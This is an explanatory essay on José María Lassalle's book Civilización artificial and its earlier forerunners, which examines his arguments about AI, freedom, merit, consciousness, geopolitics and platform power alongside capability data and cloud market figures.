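# José María Lassalle's Civilización artificial: freedom, power and artificial intelligence

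## Who is José María Lassalle, and what did he argue before 2024?

*Civilización artificial* ("Artificial Civilisation", 2024) is a book-length essay on artificial intelligence by José María Lassalle, a Spanish legal philosopher and former politician. The title refers to the order he expects around the middle of this century, in which people share the world with intelligent machines and live much of their lives in digital surroundings. Lassalle takes AI to be inevitable and asks whether people want a humanist AI that serves some purpose beyond itself or a nihilist one, by which he means technical power that grows only for the sake of more power. He came to the question through the philosophy of property and a job in government, and had already written an alarmed book about digital power, *Ciberleviatán* (2019).

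### A Locke scholar in office

Lassalle, born in Santander in 1966, took his doctorate in law at the University of Cantabria in 1999 with a thesis on John Locke and the modern foundations of property. He published the thesis in 2001 and a second book on Locke in 2003. In 2004 he won a seat in Congress, the lower house of Spain's parliament, for the People's Party, the country's main centre-right party, and he held it until December 2016. He was also secretary of state for culture from 2011 to 2016, and ran into trouble in that post over an arts patronage law and the VAT on culture. He then became secretary of state for the information society and the digital agenda. According to the bookseller Casa del Libro's author note, *José María Lassalle*, he left politics in July 2018 and went on to work as a consultant, teach philosophy of law at ICADE in Madrid and direct a forum on "technological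 humanism" at the business school Esade.

He wrote essays throughout, including *Liberales* (2010) and *Contra el populismo* (2017). In *Un liberalismo para el siglo xxi*, Brunet (2022) reviewed *Contra el populismo* and two later books, and found that in all three Lassalle worried that populists were turning the fear and resentment left by the 2001 attacks and the 2008 financial crash against liberal institutions. Lassalle's liberalism is close to liberal humanism, the view that political and technical power must serve the dignity and free judgement of individual people. He criticizes the version that reduces liberty to free trade and low wages, which Brunet says he traces to the Manchester free traders of the nineteenth century.

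In Lassalle's account, technology accelerated this process. In September 2018, two months after leaving office, he gave an interview to a Peruvian journalist, de Althaus (2018), in *La demagogia populista convence a las mayorías de que el voto es…*, and complained that social media reward emotion and denunciation and leave no room for argument. He also warned that without limits and democratic control, big data could turn into a Big Brother, a "cyber-leviathan", the image that would become the title of his next book.

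### Hobbes's sovereign and Locke's trust

The image comes from Thomas Hobbes, who published *Leviathan* in 1651, after the English Civil War. Hobbes argued that people with no common power over them live in constant fear of one another. To escape this fear, each person agrees with all the others to transfer his right to govern himself to a sovereign, either a single ruler or an assembly, that will keep the peace. The sovereign promises nothing in return, and its subjects cannot lawfully divide its power or take it back when they dislike its rule.

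Locke, writing a generation later, also began from an agreement but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that people have rights to life, liberty and possessions before any government exists. They set up a government to protect those rights and entrust it with power, so they may dismiss it if it breaks that trust. Locke gave property special importance. He held that each person owns himself and therefore his labour, and so, within limits, owns the things he has worked on.

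Roughly speaking, Lassalle fears that the digital world is sliding into Hobbes's bargain, and he looks to Locke for the way out. In the 2024 book, he also places both philosophers in an English line of thought, from Francis Bacon to Bertrand Russell, that tied knowledge of nature to the power to change it. He regards Alan Turing's work on machine intelligence as a product of that line.

### From a flood of data to a new sovereign

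The subtitle of the 2019 book refers to the collapse of liberal democracy in the face of the digital revolution. The book's seven chapters build one argument. Dorneles (2025) summarizes it chapter by chapter in *Metamorfose do Leviatã*, with more sympathy than criticism.

Lassalle's argument begins with what he calls a data tsunami. People leave a record of nearly everything they do online, and whoever holds the records can find patterns in them and predict behaviour. This power works by correlation, so it needs no theory to justify it. Meanwhile, the people who produce the data are overwhelmed by information. In a review for a philosophy journal, *Lassalle, J. M. (2019). Ciberleviatán*, García Martínez (2021) quotes two remarks that explain why this matters politically. The first is that democracy and the market won their authority as the best designs for processing complex information about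 power and the economy. The second is that people now fear having to decide when they cannot sort the information in front of them. If both are right, liberal institutions are losing their practical advantage just as citizens most want someone else to choose.

The second chapter is about the body. According to Dorneles, Lassalle argues that the liberal tradition based citizenship and rights on the idea that people have bodies, feel pain and can recognise the pain of others. Living through screens weakens that experience. Transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the body's limits, go further and treat vulnerability and death as defects to repair. Lassalle calls the resulting human type *Homo digitalis*, who is permanently connected, detached from place and short of the physical contact from which empathy grows.

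Such a person enjoys "assisted freedom", the book's best-known phrase. Nobody forbids them anything, but software makes suggestions that are usually good, and they lose the habit of choosing. Lassalle gave everyday examples to the journalist Tamara Montero (2020) of *La Voz de Galicia*. Netflix and Amazon tell customers what they will probably like, sparing them the mistakes through which people discover their tastes. A self-driving car would go further by acting on its owner's diary and work needs, and its decision would prevail if the owner departed from the plan. Lassalle's standard is Immanuel Kant's idea of the adult who dares to use his own reason. He thinks assisted people return to childhood, and that citizens who are no longer used to answering for their choices are easy prey for populists. The film and car examples are weak support for so large a claim, since viewers can ignore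 a recommendation and the car was hypothetical when he described it. The argument is stronger in the next chapter, where refusal is harder.

That chapter is titled "Algorithm: law without Law". Algorithms sort, rank and personalise what people see, and so set rules of conduct that no parliament has debated. Brunet quotes Lassalle's description of the algorithm as a "discreet legislator" that needs no state to enforce its norms. García Martínez describes this power as growing in three stages, in which companies first extracted data, then analysed it to predict behaviour, and finally began to prescribe behaviour. This happens under cognitive capitalism, an economy whose main source of profit is data and knowledge. Users work unpaid for the platforms, the large digital companies whose services they depend on. Lassalle's strongest example, also from the conversation with Montero, is credit. An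 algorithm uses a person's spending record to decide whether he gets a card, and in the United States, Lassalle said, a person without one hardly exists. He added that European law specifies what a yogurt must be but had nothing comparable for that algorithm.

Lassalle turns next to robots and unemployment. The Mexican historian Enrique Krauze, who wrote the prologue, compares the new fear of unemployment with that of the Luddites, the English artisans who took up arms against textile machinery. Krauze says the Luddites were wrong, because mechanisation ended up creating more and better jobs, but he expects this time to be different, since AI can replace intellectual and even emotional abilities as well as muscle. Lassalle, in Dorneles's summary, is more cautious. He argues that earlier industrial revolutions displaced workers from particular sectors, whereas this one threatens the whole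 social fabric, and nobody can guarantee that new activities will absorb the people it displaces. Both men are only forecasting, but Lassalle's argument depends on the forecast because it assumes a large class of frightened people with little bargaining power.

The sixth chapter combines these arguments in the Cyberleviathan, Lassalle's image of a digital power that replaces democracy without violence by offering security and guidance. A population he calls a cognitive proletariat gives up its rights in exchange for safety and connection, and a universal basic income, which technology magnates favour, pacifies people without work. Lassalle regards that income as closer to patronage than to equality. He answers the objection that dictatorships provoke resistance by arguing that digital surveillance can find possible opponents before they act. Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who sided with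 the Nazis, had imagined a democracy of acclamation around a leader in the 1920s. Lassalle told Montero that the fascist regimes that followed failed because they could never militarise society completely or root out opposition.

Lassalle clearly draws on Hobbes, but his account differs. Hobbes's subjects make a deliberate agreement because they fear one another, while Lassalle's are worn out by choice and drift into theirs by accepting one convenience after another. Hobbes also requires an identifiable sovereign. In Dorneles's retelling of Lassalle, power belongs sometimes to a global elite of shareholders and programmers and sometimes to the algorithms themselves, while Brunet reports a "technopower" with a Chinese and an American version. This ambiguity is awkward for a liberal, who asks first who holds power and who can take it away.

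### What the "liberal uprising" demanded

The last chapter, "Sublevación liberal", calls for a revolt through a new contract. Krauze describes it as a pact between humanity and technology that would secure freedom, protect the ownership of data and create digital rights for an "augmented citizenship". A minimal state with the power to regulate would enforce it. Krauze enjoys the irony that Lassalle, a disciple of Locke, borrows the idea of a pact from Hobbes to defend liberty.

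Dorneles adds detail. Lassalle wanted law that confronts monopolies and regulates algorithms, and an ethics that values the body, sensibility and empathy against the transhumanists. He expected Europe to lead, because he saw the United States as captive to Silicon Valley and China as a digital autocracy already. Brunet likewise has Lassalle calling for an end to the monopolies of cognitive capitalism. In his account the cognitive proletariat would become digital citizens, living under principles of justice chosen from what the American philosopher John Rawls called the original position, a thought experiment in which people agree on the rules of society without knowing what place they will have in it. (Brunet credits these passages to the 2017 book, probably by a slip, since the uprising is the closing chapter of the one from 2019.)

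Property rights in personal data were part of the remedy. Krauze and Dorneles both list them. García Martínez and Brunet do not, as García Martínez mentions only a set of recipes in the final chapter and Brunet concentrates on monopolies and citizenship. But Lassalle made the proposal plainly himself in his 2018 interview with de Althaus. He said that nobody currently owned the data people leave behind when they work, chat or move about with a smart device, so the digital economy had grown up without a foundation in property. He wanted to own his data, make money from them and negotiate with the companies over the goods and services derived from them. That would require a minimal state in the digital world, in the spirit of Adam Smith, to define and protect the property.

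The argument resembles Locke's account of property. Data are the trace of a person's own activity, so whoever produces them should have the first claim to them. Neither Krauze nor any of the three commentators says much about how the right would work, such as whether a person could sell his data outright or only license them, or who owns the record of a conversation between two people.

By February 2020, Lassalle saw ownership as one instrument among several. He told Montero that the law might regulate how algorithms run, or let citizens decide who uses their data and at what price. It might even give algorithms a "social function" and take them out of corporate control after some years. The last idea is bold for a former centre-right politician, and all these measures together would be a lot for a minimal state to carry out.

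### The step to the 2024 book

The pandemic persuaded him that the danger was now closer. In *Humanismo tecnológico o deshumanización*, an online lecture from May 2020, Lassalle (2020) described lockdown as a source of "biggest data" because people were working, talking and amusing themselves on screens all day and handing over the resulting data without legal safeguards.

*El liberalismo herido* ("Wounded Liberalism", 2021) brought together Lassalle's two earlier themes, populism and digital power, starting from the attack on the US Capitol that January. Lassalle feared a *democradura*, the French political theorist Pierre Rosanvallon's word for a dictatorship that keeps the outward look of a democracy, and he thought AI could supply its means of control. In his view, the assault stopped because a few technology companies blocked Donald Trump's accounts, which showed him that these companies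 already held a sovereignty of their own.

*Civilización artificial* followed from the same Barcelona publisher, Arpa. The listing in Bookish's *Civilización artificial* gives the full subtitle, *Sabiduría o sustitución: el dilema humano ante la IA* ("Wisdom or replacement: the human dilemma before AI"), and a length of 192 pages. After a short introduction come eight chapters, whose titles in English are:

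1. The Faustian dilemma of AI
2. Towards artificial civilisation
3. Geopolitics of the machines
4. Promethean apotheosis of AI
5. Hegemony, will to power and platforms
6. Platonic utopia in the Cloud
7. Surviving in authenticity
8. Wisdom to govern the machines

The fifth is the longest, at 32 pages. The contents list, the introduction and the opening of chapter 1, up to page 21, are free to read online. Readers without the book have to rely on reviews, interviews and Lassalle's own articles for the rest.

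Ricardo Dudda's 2024 review in *Libros*, the book pages of the Spanish-language magazine Letras Libres, gives the fullest account of the topics in *Civilización artificial*. Dudda lists the rivalry between China and the United States, the race for chips and autonomous weapons, the companies that own the internet's infrastructure, the damage AI may do to the idea of merit, and the rules under which humans and machines might live together. He also points out that Lassalle passes over the tools most people now think of as AI, such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. The book's subject is AI in general, including the recommendation and ranking algorithms that Lassalle had already written about in 2019.

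## Why does the book say that AI threatens human freedom?

In *Ciberleviatán*, Lassalle worried that "assisted freedom" would make people lose the habit of choosing. In *Civilización artificial* (2024), he makes the larger claim that AI is ending liberal societies' need for ordinary people's intelligence, which was part of the reason those societies gave them standing.

Lassalle draws on the Italian writer Claudio Magris, who wrote in *Utopia and Disenchantment*, published at the turn of the century, that much would depend on whether our civilisation fought nihilism or carried it to its final consequences. Lassalle specifies what was at stake: the survival of democracy, the climate, and AI in the hands of unscrupulous companies or dictatorships. He regards AI as the most complete case of technological nihilism.

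### From the Bastille to a machine that is "someone"

The introduction and the opening of chapter 1 move quickly between history, philosophy and forecast. Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Liberal civilisation grew out of the French Revolution of 1789 and the steam engine that James Watt had patented twenty years before. The revolutionaries proclaimed a universal dignity, which Lassalle ties to human intelligence. Industrial capitalism then ranked that intelligence and put a value on it through work.
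2. AI researchers set out to copy human intelligence without its defects. As the copy becomes more efficient than the original, it replaces people at work and undercuts the value that work gave them.
3. Daily life meanwhile moves into the cloud, into surroundings that AI systems run. People begin to live, and to form their identities, under conditions that are almost wholly man-made.
4. Around the middle of the century, AI becomes "strong", with cognitive autonomy and mental states of its own. Humans then stand in a relation of alterity to it, meaning that they face a "someone" and no longer a thing, and they have no ethical code that tells them whether to treat it as a subordinate or an equal.

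Lassalle fears that if all this happens, AI could become "the new measure of all things", the role that the Greek philosopher Protagoras gave to human beings.

Lassalle's argument relies heavily on a link between dignity and intelligence, which the history only half supports. The Declaration of the Rights of Man of August 1789 derived rights from birth. Under article 1, everyone is born free and equal regardless of intelligence, so a machine that outthinks a citizen takes none of those rights away. Lassalle's worry fits article 6 much better, which opened public office to all citizens according to their capacity, with no distinction except their virtues and talents. This made talent the proper ground for holding a position, and a better artificial talent upsets that.

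He also cites a precedent for how badly such an upset can go. By his reckoning, Western countries took a century of conflict, from the revolutions of 1848 to the end of the Second World War, to reconcile the promises of the French Revolution with the effects of industrialization. They did so through the welfare state, a bargain between capital and labour that created a mass middle class and that he thinks is now collapsing. But the precedent also gives some reason for hope, because after machines upset the value of work, people used politics to share out the gains.

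### Arendt's emigrants

In discussing the move into the cloud, Lassalle relies on Hannah Arendt, the German-American political thinker who published *The Human Condition* in 1958, a year after the first satellite went into orbit. She used "the human condition" to mean the circumstances under which people live, such as life on Earth, work and the presence of others. She thought emigration to another planet would be the most radical change imaginable in those circumstances. The emigrants would still be human, but they would depend on surroundings they had largely made themselves.

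Lassalle argues that AI is bringing about this migration without anyone physically leaving Earth. In his account, machines spread over the planet while people shift their sense of who they are into a virtual space. He considers this a bigger leap than the one Arendt pictured, because the artificial surroundings also shape an artificial identity.

The comparison is loose, because colonists on Mars would die if the air supply failed, whereas a person can put down a phone or leave the metaverse, which Lassalle gives as an example. Arendt also held that whatever people make becomes part of their condition, so cities and laws have been part of it for thousands of years. Digital surroundings are new in that they respond to their users. A feed rearranges itself for each user based on a prediction about that user, whereas a street looks the same to everyone who walks down it, so neighbours can argue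 about it. Ricardo Dudda's review in Letras Libres opens with Arendt's remark that the human world feels real and reliable because the things in it outlast the activity that produced them. Dudda uses this to explain why people feel dizzy about AI in general, but it applies especially to surroundings that software keeps rearranging.

Lassalle is less careful with Arendt's account of work. He says that AI replaces her *Homo faber*, the human being as maker, and treats this figure as the support of humanity's labouring life. Arendt distinguished labour, the endless effort of staying alive, from work, the making of durable things. She located freedom in action, by which she meant people starting something new among their equals through what they say and do. On her account, freedom would therefore still be possible if machines took over all the labour and making. She feared that people who had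 learned to value themselves only as labourers would not know what to do with that freedom. She had automation in mind, and this fear supports Lassalle's case better than the space travel does.

### Freedom as answering for a choice

Lassalle does not formally define freedom in the introduction, but he uses the word consistently. He takes from Magris the idea that peoples can change their future if they want to progress freely and are ready to accept responsibility for the consequences. He praises the prudence that comes from learning to doubt, and prefers the wisdom of people who ask questions to the knowledge of experts who make assertions. He was already using the word this way in 2019, when he wrote that the data economy weakens both freedom and people's capacity to decide (quoted in García Martínez).

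Freedom in this sense is the ability to weigh a matter, choose, and take responsibility for the result. It differs from what the British philosopher Isaiah Berlin called "negative liberty", the absence of interference by others. A man whose software picks his films, route and investments may have complete negative liberty, since nobody stops him from doing anything. Lassalle would still call him less free than his grandfather, who made such choices badly but knew he was making them.

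This argument should trouble a liberal, because Berlin warned in 1958 that once rulers identify freedom with the proper use of reason, they can claim to know better than people themselves what people really want. A viewer who accepts a suggestion may still have used his judgment. People have always relied on doctors, maps and well-read friends, and handing over a decision is a decision too. Lassalle needs some way to distinguish ordinary reliance from giving up one's judgment. A plausible test is whether the person could check the advice, refuse it without much loss, and explain afterwards why he took it. Film recommendations mostly pass this test, but a credit score that nobody can inspect fails it.

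The same idea of freedom explains why he ends the introduction with Ernst Jünger's novel *The Glass Bees* (1957), in which an unemployed cavalry officer seeks work with a manufacturer of tiny robots. Jünger wrote that human and technical perfection are incompatible, and that whoever wants one must sacrifice the other. Lassalle then asks readers whether we want AI to be perfect or imperfect. If people learn to judge by making mistakes, a technology that removes every mistake also removes the practice. But Jünger's remark is doubtful as a general law, and a line from a novel isn't evidence for it. For example, a sharper scanner doesn't make a surgeon any worse, and may give the surgeon more to judge than before.

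### The manager and the better forecast

The most concrete version of the threat concerns merit. Lassalle says, in a sentence Dudda quotes in Letras Libres, that AI "introduces a wedge that breaks the epistemic legitimacy" by which merit and ability have justified some people's authority over others. In other words, some people have had authority because they know more, and AI undermines that justification.

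At a hypothetical chain of clothes shops, twenty buyers defer to the head of purchasing because, over fifteen years, she has been right more often than they have about what will sell. Each decision is a yes or no, and she gets 70 in 100 right. The company then installs a system that gets 80 right. If her mistakes and the system's are unrelated, they will disagree about 38 decisions in every 100. The system will be right in 24 of those and she will be right in 14, so each time she overrules it, the odds are nearly two to one that she is wrong.

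If she always follows the system, the buyers can fairly ask what she adds. If she trusts her own judgment instead, she costs the company money and has to explain why. Most likely she will approve whatever the system recommends, keeping her title and salary and taking the blame when it is wrong. Lassalle understands freedom as both judging and answering for the result, and she would then be answering for decisions she no longer makes.

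If she could recognise the 14 cases in which she is right and the system is wrong, and followed the system in the rest, 94 decisions in 100 would be right. Knowing when to distrust the system would be a new and valuable kind of merit, though people who were good at the old kind may not have it. Authority also has sources other than merit. The buyers obey her partly because the company appointed her and can dismiss her, and because somebody has to settle arguments and decide what the shops are trying to be. Similarly, a finance minister can have authority without being the best economist in the country. The merit argument is strong against experts whose standing rests on being right, but much weaker against people who hold power because others chose them and can remove them.

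### Capable machines and conscious ones

Lassalle predicts that general AI, able to handle many kinds of task, will arrive soon, and that strong AI will follow around the middle of the century. He writes that strong AI "is expected" to reach cognitive autonomy then, but does not say who expects it. In *¿Puede la inteligencia artificial desplazar la creatividad?*, an article on AI and creativity, he refers to "strong or general" AI as if they were the same thing. The book is right to separate them, because the evidence about what AI can do is very different from the evidence about whether it has a mind.

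The best-known measure of AI capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives a model many tasks and records how long skilled people need for each. The model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon of the leading models on METR's original chart doubled every four months, or grew eightfold a year. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5, an OpenAI model that joined the chart in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer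 tasks, and some abilities continue to improve exponentially.

The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single figure. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the human testers needed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

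A horizon of eight hours does not mean that AI can do a professional's full day of work. METR explains that the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times come from people new to a project, who are slower than those who know it well. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. The November tests included some work of this kind, and models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

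Lassalle's first forecast has therefore held up well for work whose answers can be checked, but less well for deciding what is worth doing. The purchasing manager is exposed because sales show within weeks whether she was right. A colleague who decides what the company should look like in ten years is safer for now. If Lassalle uses "cognitive autonomy" to mean only that a machine can carry out long intellectual tasks unaided, the middle of the century looks far too late a date for it.

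A time horizon measures finished tasks, not mental states, and a system could finish every task without any experience of doing so. To estimate whether AI systems are conscious, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) combined 13 rival views of consciousness in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*. They listed 206 properties that might count as evidence under at least one view, including self-representation and being made of carbon, and asked experts how likely a given system was to have them. They used the answers to update the probability of consciousness under each view, then weighted the views by how plausible a small panel of experts found them. Overall, the evidence was against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively, and under some of the views it was in favour. The evidence against consciousness was much stronger for ELIZA, a simple chatbot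 from the 1960s, while the evidence for chickens strongly supported consciousness.

Those results concern models that are now two years old, so they cannot settle whether current ones are conscious, but they do show the problem with predicting a date for conscious AI. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research (2025)* cites a large survey of scientific theories, according to which conscious AI could realistically arrive in the near term if computational functionalism is true. Computational functionalism holds that the right kind of information processing is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. If it is false, and consciousness depends on something in living bodies, progress in computing will not produce consciousness by 2050 or any other date. Lassalle's forecast depends on this philosophical premise, but he does not argue for it.

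People would not easily recognise the moment if it came. *AI and Consciousness (2026)* points out that developers train today's models to imitate what humans say, including about their feelings, so a model's report of an inner life can be just role-play. Lassalle partly recognises this when he writes of a "something" that aspires to be "someone" by imitating us. The imitation could be enough to change how people behave. They may defer to a machine, confide in it or feel bound by its wishes even if it has no inner life. Shiller and colleagues list this as a danger, along with the opposite one of mistreating a being that does feel.

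Strong AI therefore matters less to freedom than Lassalle supposes. The manager loses her authority to a forecasting system whether or not it has feelings. Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian from whom Lassalle borrows the phrase *Homo deus*, stressed this point in his book of that name. He argued that intelligence was separating from consciousness, and that unconscious algorithms could deprive people of their economic and political importance just by doing the work better. Lassalle passes over this argument, which would have spared him his most speculative step. If machines did come to have minds, the new problem would be what people owe them, which is a separate question from how they affect human freedom.

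### Did AI begin without ethics?

Lassalle also accuses researchers of having pursued AI from the start with no ethical reference of any kind and no protocols for assessing its final purposes. This accusation is wrong as stated, and the counterexample comes from his own account. He traces AI's early development through cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Its founder, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, spent much of his later life warning about what it might do.

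In January 1947 Wiener published a letter in *The Atlantic* refusing to give his wartime research to a man working on guided missiles. The next year, in *Cybernetics*, he wrote that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm and that the new one would devalue the human brain, at least in its more routine decisions. He foresaw that people of average ability might have nothing left to sell that anyone would buy, and he concluded that society would need values other than buying and selling. Lassalle makes the same argument about work three quarters of a century later. Wiener also took his concerns to trade union leaders. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he discussed machines that act too fast for people to intervene, and urged their makers to be quite sure that the purpose they build in is the one they really want.

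Lassalle would have a better case if he said that AI researchers did not listen to ethical warnings. Turing, in the 1950 paper that Lassalle treats as AI's founding manifesto, gave the fear of thinking machines one short, joking paragraph. The proposal for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, from which the field took its name, set out a programme on language, abstraction and self-improvement and did not discuss consequences. When Wiener's *Science* article appeared, Arthur Samuel, who had written a famous draughts-playing program, published a refutation in the same journal, arguing that machines have no will and only carry out their programmers' intentions. So there was ethical argument in prominent places from the beginning, but, as Lassalle says, no protocol obliged researchers to act on it.

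### Inevitable AI, open future

Lassalle calls AI inevitable, but he also tells people alive today that they can still correct the future because it is not settled. These claims are easiest to reconcile if he means that AI will certainly exist but its character is undecided. His history of the steam engine fits this reading, since the factories came anyway but people had to fight for the welfare state.

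Even so, Lassalle concedes more than he needs to by calling AI "inevitable". In an episode of the Carnegie Council's series *Values and Interests*, Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, argued that technology reflects deliberate human decisions about what to build and who benefits. On that view, AI results from many separate decisions, some of which people can refuse to make, rather than being a single thing that must arrive and then receive a humanist or a nihilist character. Lassalle makes such refusals hard to imagine when he writes that AI has utopian and determinist "DNA", or that it runs towards consciousness at dizzying speed. Those phrases imply that the machine has a will, and they leave out the companies and governments that pay for it. They also fit poorly with his defence of freedom as the readiness to answer for one's choices, because people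 don't have to answer for something that was inevitable.

The book's other tension is over *Homo deus*. In the introduction, Lassalle presents it as a goal that a humanist AI would help us reach, evolving from the *Homo digitalis* we are into the *Homo deus* we could be. A few pages later, the same transformation has become a "Frankenstein crossroads" at which humans give life to self-aware things and democratic, industrial civilisation dies. Mary Shelley's novel suggests one way to reconcile these views, because much of its misery follows from Victor Frankenstein abandoning the living creature he made. A humanity that created new minds and took responsibility for them would have grown up in just the way Lassalle wants.

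That reading is generous, and Lassalle's use of Jünger counts against it. Lassalle asks readers to accept imperfection, value doubt and distrust the technologists' dream of a mind without defects. But he then offers them the prospect of becoming gods as the humanist alternative. He could have drawn the same lesson about responsibility from parents or engineers, who also answer for what they bring into the world and know that they can get it wrong.

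## Who controls AI, and why does Lassalle fear for democracy?

Lassalle wants people to decide what AI is for, yet most people have no say over the companies and governments that build it. In his introduction, he warns that general AI will destabilise societies that have no political means of governing it. According to Ricardo Dudda's review in Letras Libres, Lassalle sees power for now in the hands of China and the United States, which are racing each other, and of the big technology companies, which are increasingly beyond the control of the democracies that ought to supervise them.

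### Confucians and Calvinists

Lassalle describes China and the United States as opposed models. China has a "digital Confucianism" that combines despotism with consumption, so people can buy goods but cannot choose their rulers. The United States has "silicon Calvinism", a technological neoliberalism that tends towards monopoly and rests on Google, Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Apple and Microsoft.

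Dudda does not explain the religious labels, but Lassalle had used the Calvinist comparison before. In an interview published in Portuguese by IHU Unisinos (2020), he likened a person's digital footprint to original sin. He said that Catholics can free themselves of guilt by confessing, but Calvinists carry it all their lives, like people who cannot get a credit card because of their spending record. The phrase also recalls the German sociologist Max Weber, who argued that Calvinists came to see worldly success as a sign of God's favour. In *Tecnología y poder*, the Spanish political scientist Fernando Vallespín finds a similar attitude among technology magnates. Peter Thiel, a founder of the data company Palantir, sees the entrepreneur as a "creator of worlds" who is entitled to keep a monopoly if it creates enough value. Thiel wrote in 2009 that he no longer thought freedom and democracy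 were compatible.

"Digital Confucianism" is a poorer label. Confucian thinkers defended hierarchy, but they also held that a ruler should govern by moral example and that good officials should tell him when he is wrong. Mass surveillance is closer to the ideas of their ancient rivals, the Legalists, who trusted in strict laws and punishments. The Chinese state has also brought its own platforms under control. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was to begin, and the next year they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. So platforms do not overpower every state, but in the passage Dudda quotes, Lassalle limits his claim to "democratic governments".

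### Chips, metals and weapons

According to Dudda, the book treats innovation in AI as a matter of geopolitical survival. A government might agree because whoever controls one link in the chip supply chain can hold back a rival. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, relying on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

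The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, provided about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, mostly to subsidise factories in the United States. Companies that took the money had to agree not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. That condition supports Lassalle's reading of the Act as a move in the contest. The Act also funds research in fields such as nanotechnology, clean energy and quantum computing, but the companies remain private, so Dudda goes too far in writing that it "centralises" these fields under national security.

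China's advantage is in rare earths, seventeen metals of which it refines about nine tenths of the world's supply. Dudda says they are necessary for making chips. Chip factories do use small amounts, for instance to polish silicon wafers, but industry needs them much more for the powerful magnets in motors, drones and missiles. They therefore matter at least as much to the military side of the rivalry. Lassalle expects the future of war to depend on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Each government has a reason to build these weapons because the other might, and neither has to say what they are ultimately for. This is close to Lassalle's idea of nihilism as power without purpose.

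### How a company comes to know more than a government

The second part of Lassalle's account concerns cognitive capitalism. He considers platforms "much more than simple digital companies" because they own the infrastructure that economy runs on and set the terms for everyone else who uses it.

In rough outline, a company that owns something others cannot easily do without, such as a search engine or an online marketplace, collects data from every use and predicts behaviour from it, as Lassalle described in 2019. It uses the predictions to improve the service, which attracts more users and produces more data. A government learns about the same people later and in less detail, through surveys and tax returns, and has to ask the company for the rest. By the time lawmakers understand a product well enough to write a rule for it, the company has changed the product. Dudda adds that hearings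 in the US Senate showed how little some legislators knew about the companies they were questioning.

Dudda names two forerunners. Shoshana Zuboff, an American social psychologist, argued in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that companies collect more data than they need to run their services. In her account, they sell advertisers predictions based on the surplus and eventually steer people's behaviour, which is also the final stage in *Ciberleviatán*. Evgeny Morozov, a writer born in Belarus, attacked "solutionism", the belief that every collective problem has a technical solution. He partly influenced Lassalle's distrust of technologists who only know how to push things further.

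In a long review of Zuboff's book, Morozov complained that she blamed surveillance for much that ordinary capitalist competition explains better. Their disagreement affects the remedy. Strong privacy law would do much to fix the problem if its cause is surveillance, but if the cause is ownership of the infrastructure, a company could respect everyone's privacy and still have too much power.

### Does Amazon own the cloud?

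Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage, so a bank or a ministry can run its systems in Amazon's data centres without building its own. Dudda greatly overstates its reach when he writes that AWS controls the world's cloud infrastructure "almost completely". He does not quote the book for this claim, so the error may not be Lassalle's.

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates for a cloud market worth $168 billion that quarter.

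| Company | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

The claim was already wrong when Dudda made it in 2024. Amazon's share had been declining since it peaked at just over 32% in 2021, according to Lightwave's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google command 63% of the cloud infrastructure services market* (2025).

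The three leaders together look more like what Lassalle fears. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts their joint share at 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% the year after. In the 2026 figures, it is back at 61%. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, which gives 10,000 for a complete monopoly. The cloud market scores about 1,350, below the 1,800 mark above which American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated.

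Market share understates dependence, though, because a company with a quarter of the market can still be indispensable to its customers. In October 2025 a fault in one group of Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted Snapchat, several British banks and the UK tax authority's website, and none of them could move to Microsoft that morning.

AWS fits the rest of the mechanism badly, because it earns its money by renting out computing services and its customers still own their files. Amazon's shop is a better example of how data gives a company power. Independent sellers trade there in competition with Amazon itself, and in 2020 the European Commission objected that Amazon was using their private sales data to decide what to sell. In December 2022 Amazon gave the Commission a legally binding promise to stop. The case confirms Lassalle's account of how platforms gain their advantage, but it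 also shows that a regulator can act against one, though slowly.

### Three trillion dollars and some newcomers

Since the book appeared, the largest technology companies have begun spending on a scale that few states could match. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count reported in Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), which summarizes the same count more fully, divides the total into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Alphabet alone has promised over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier.

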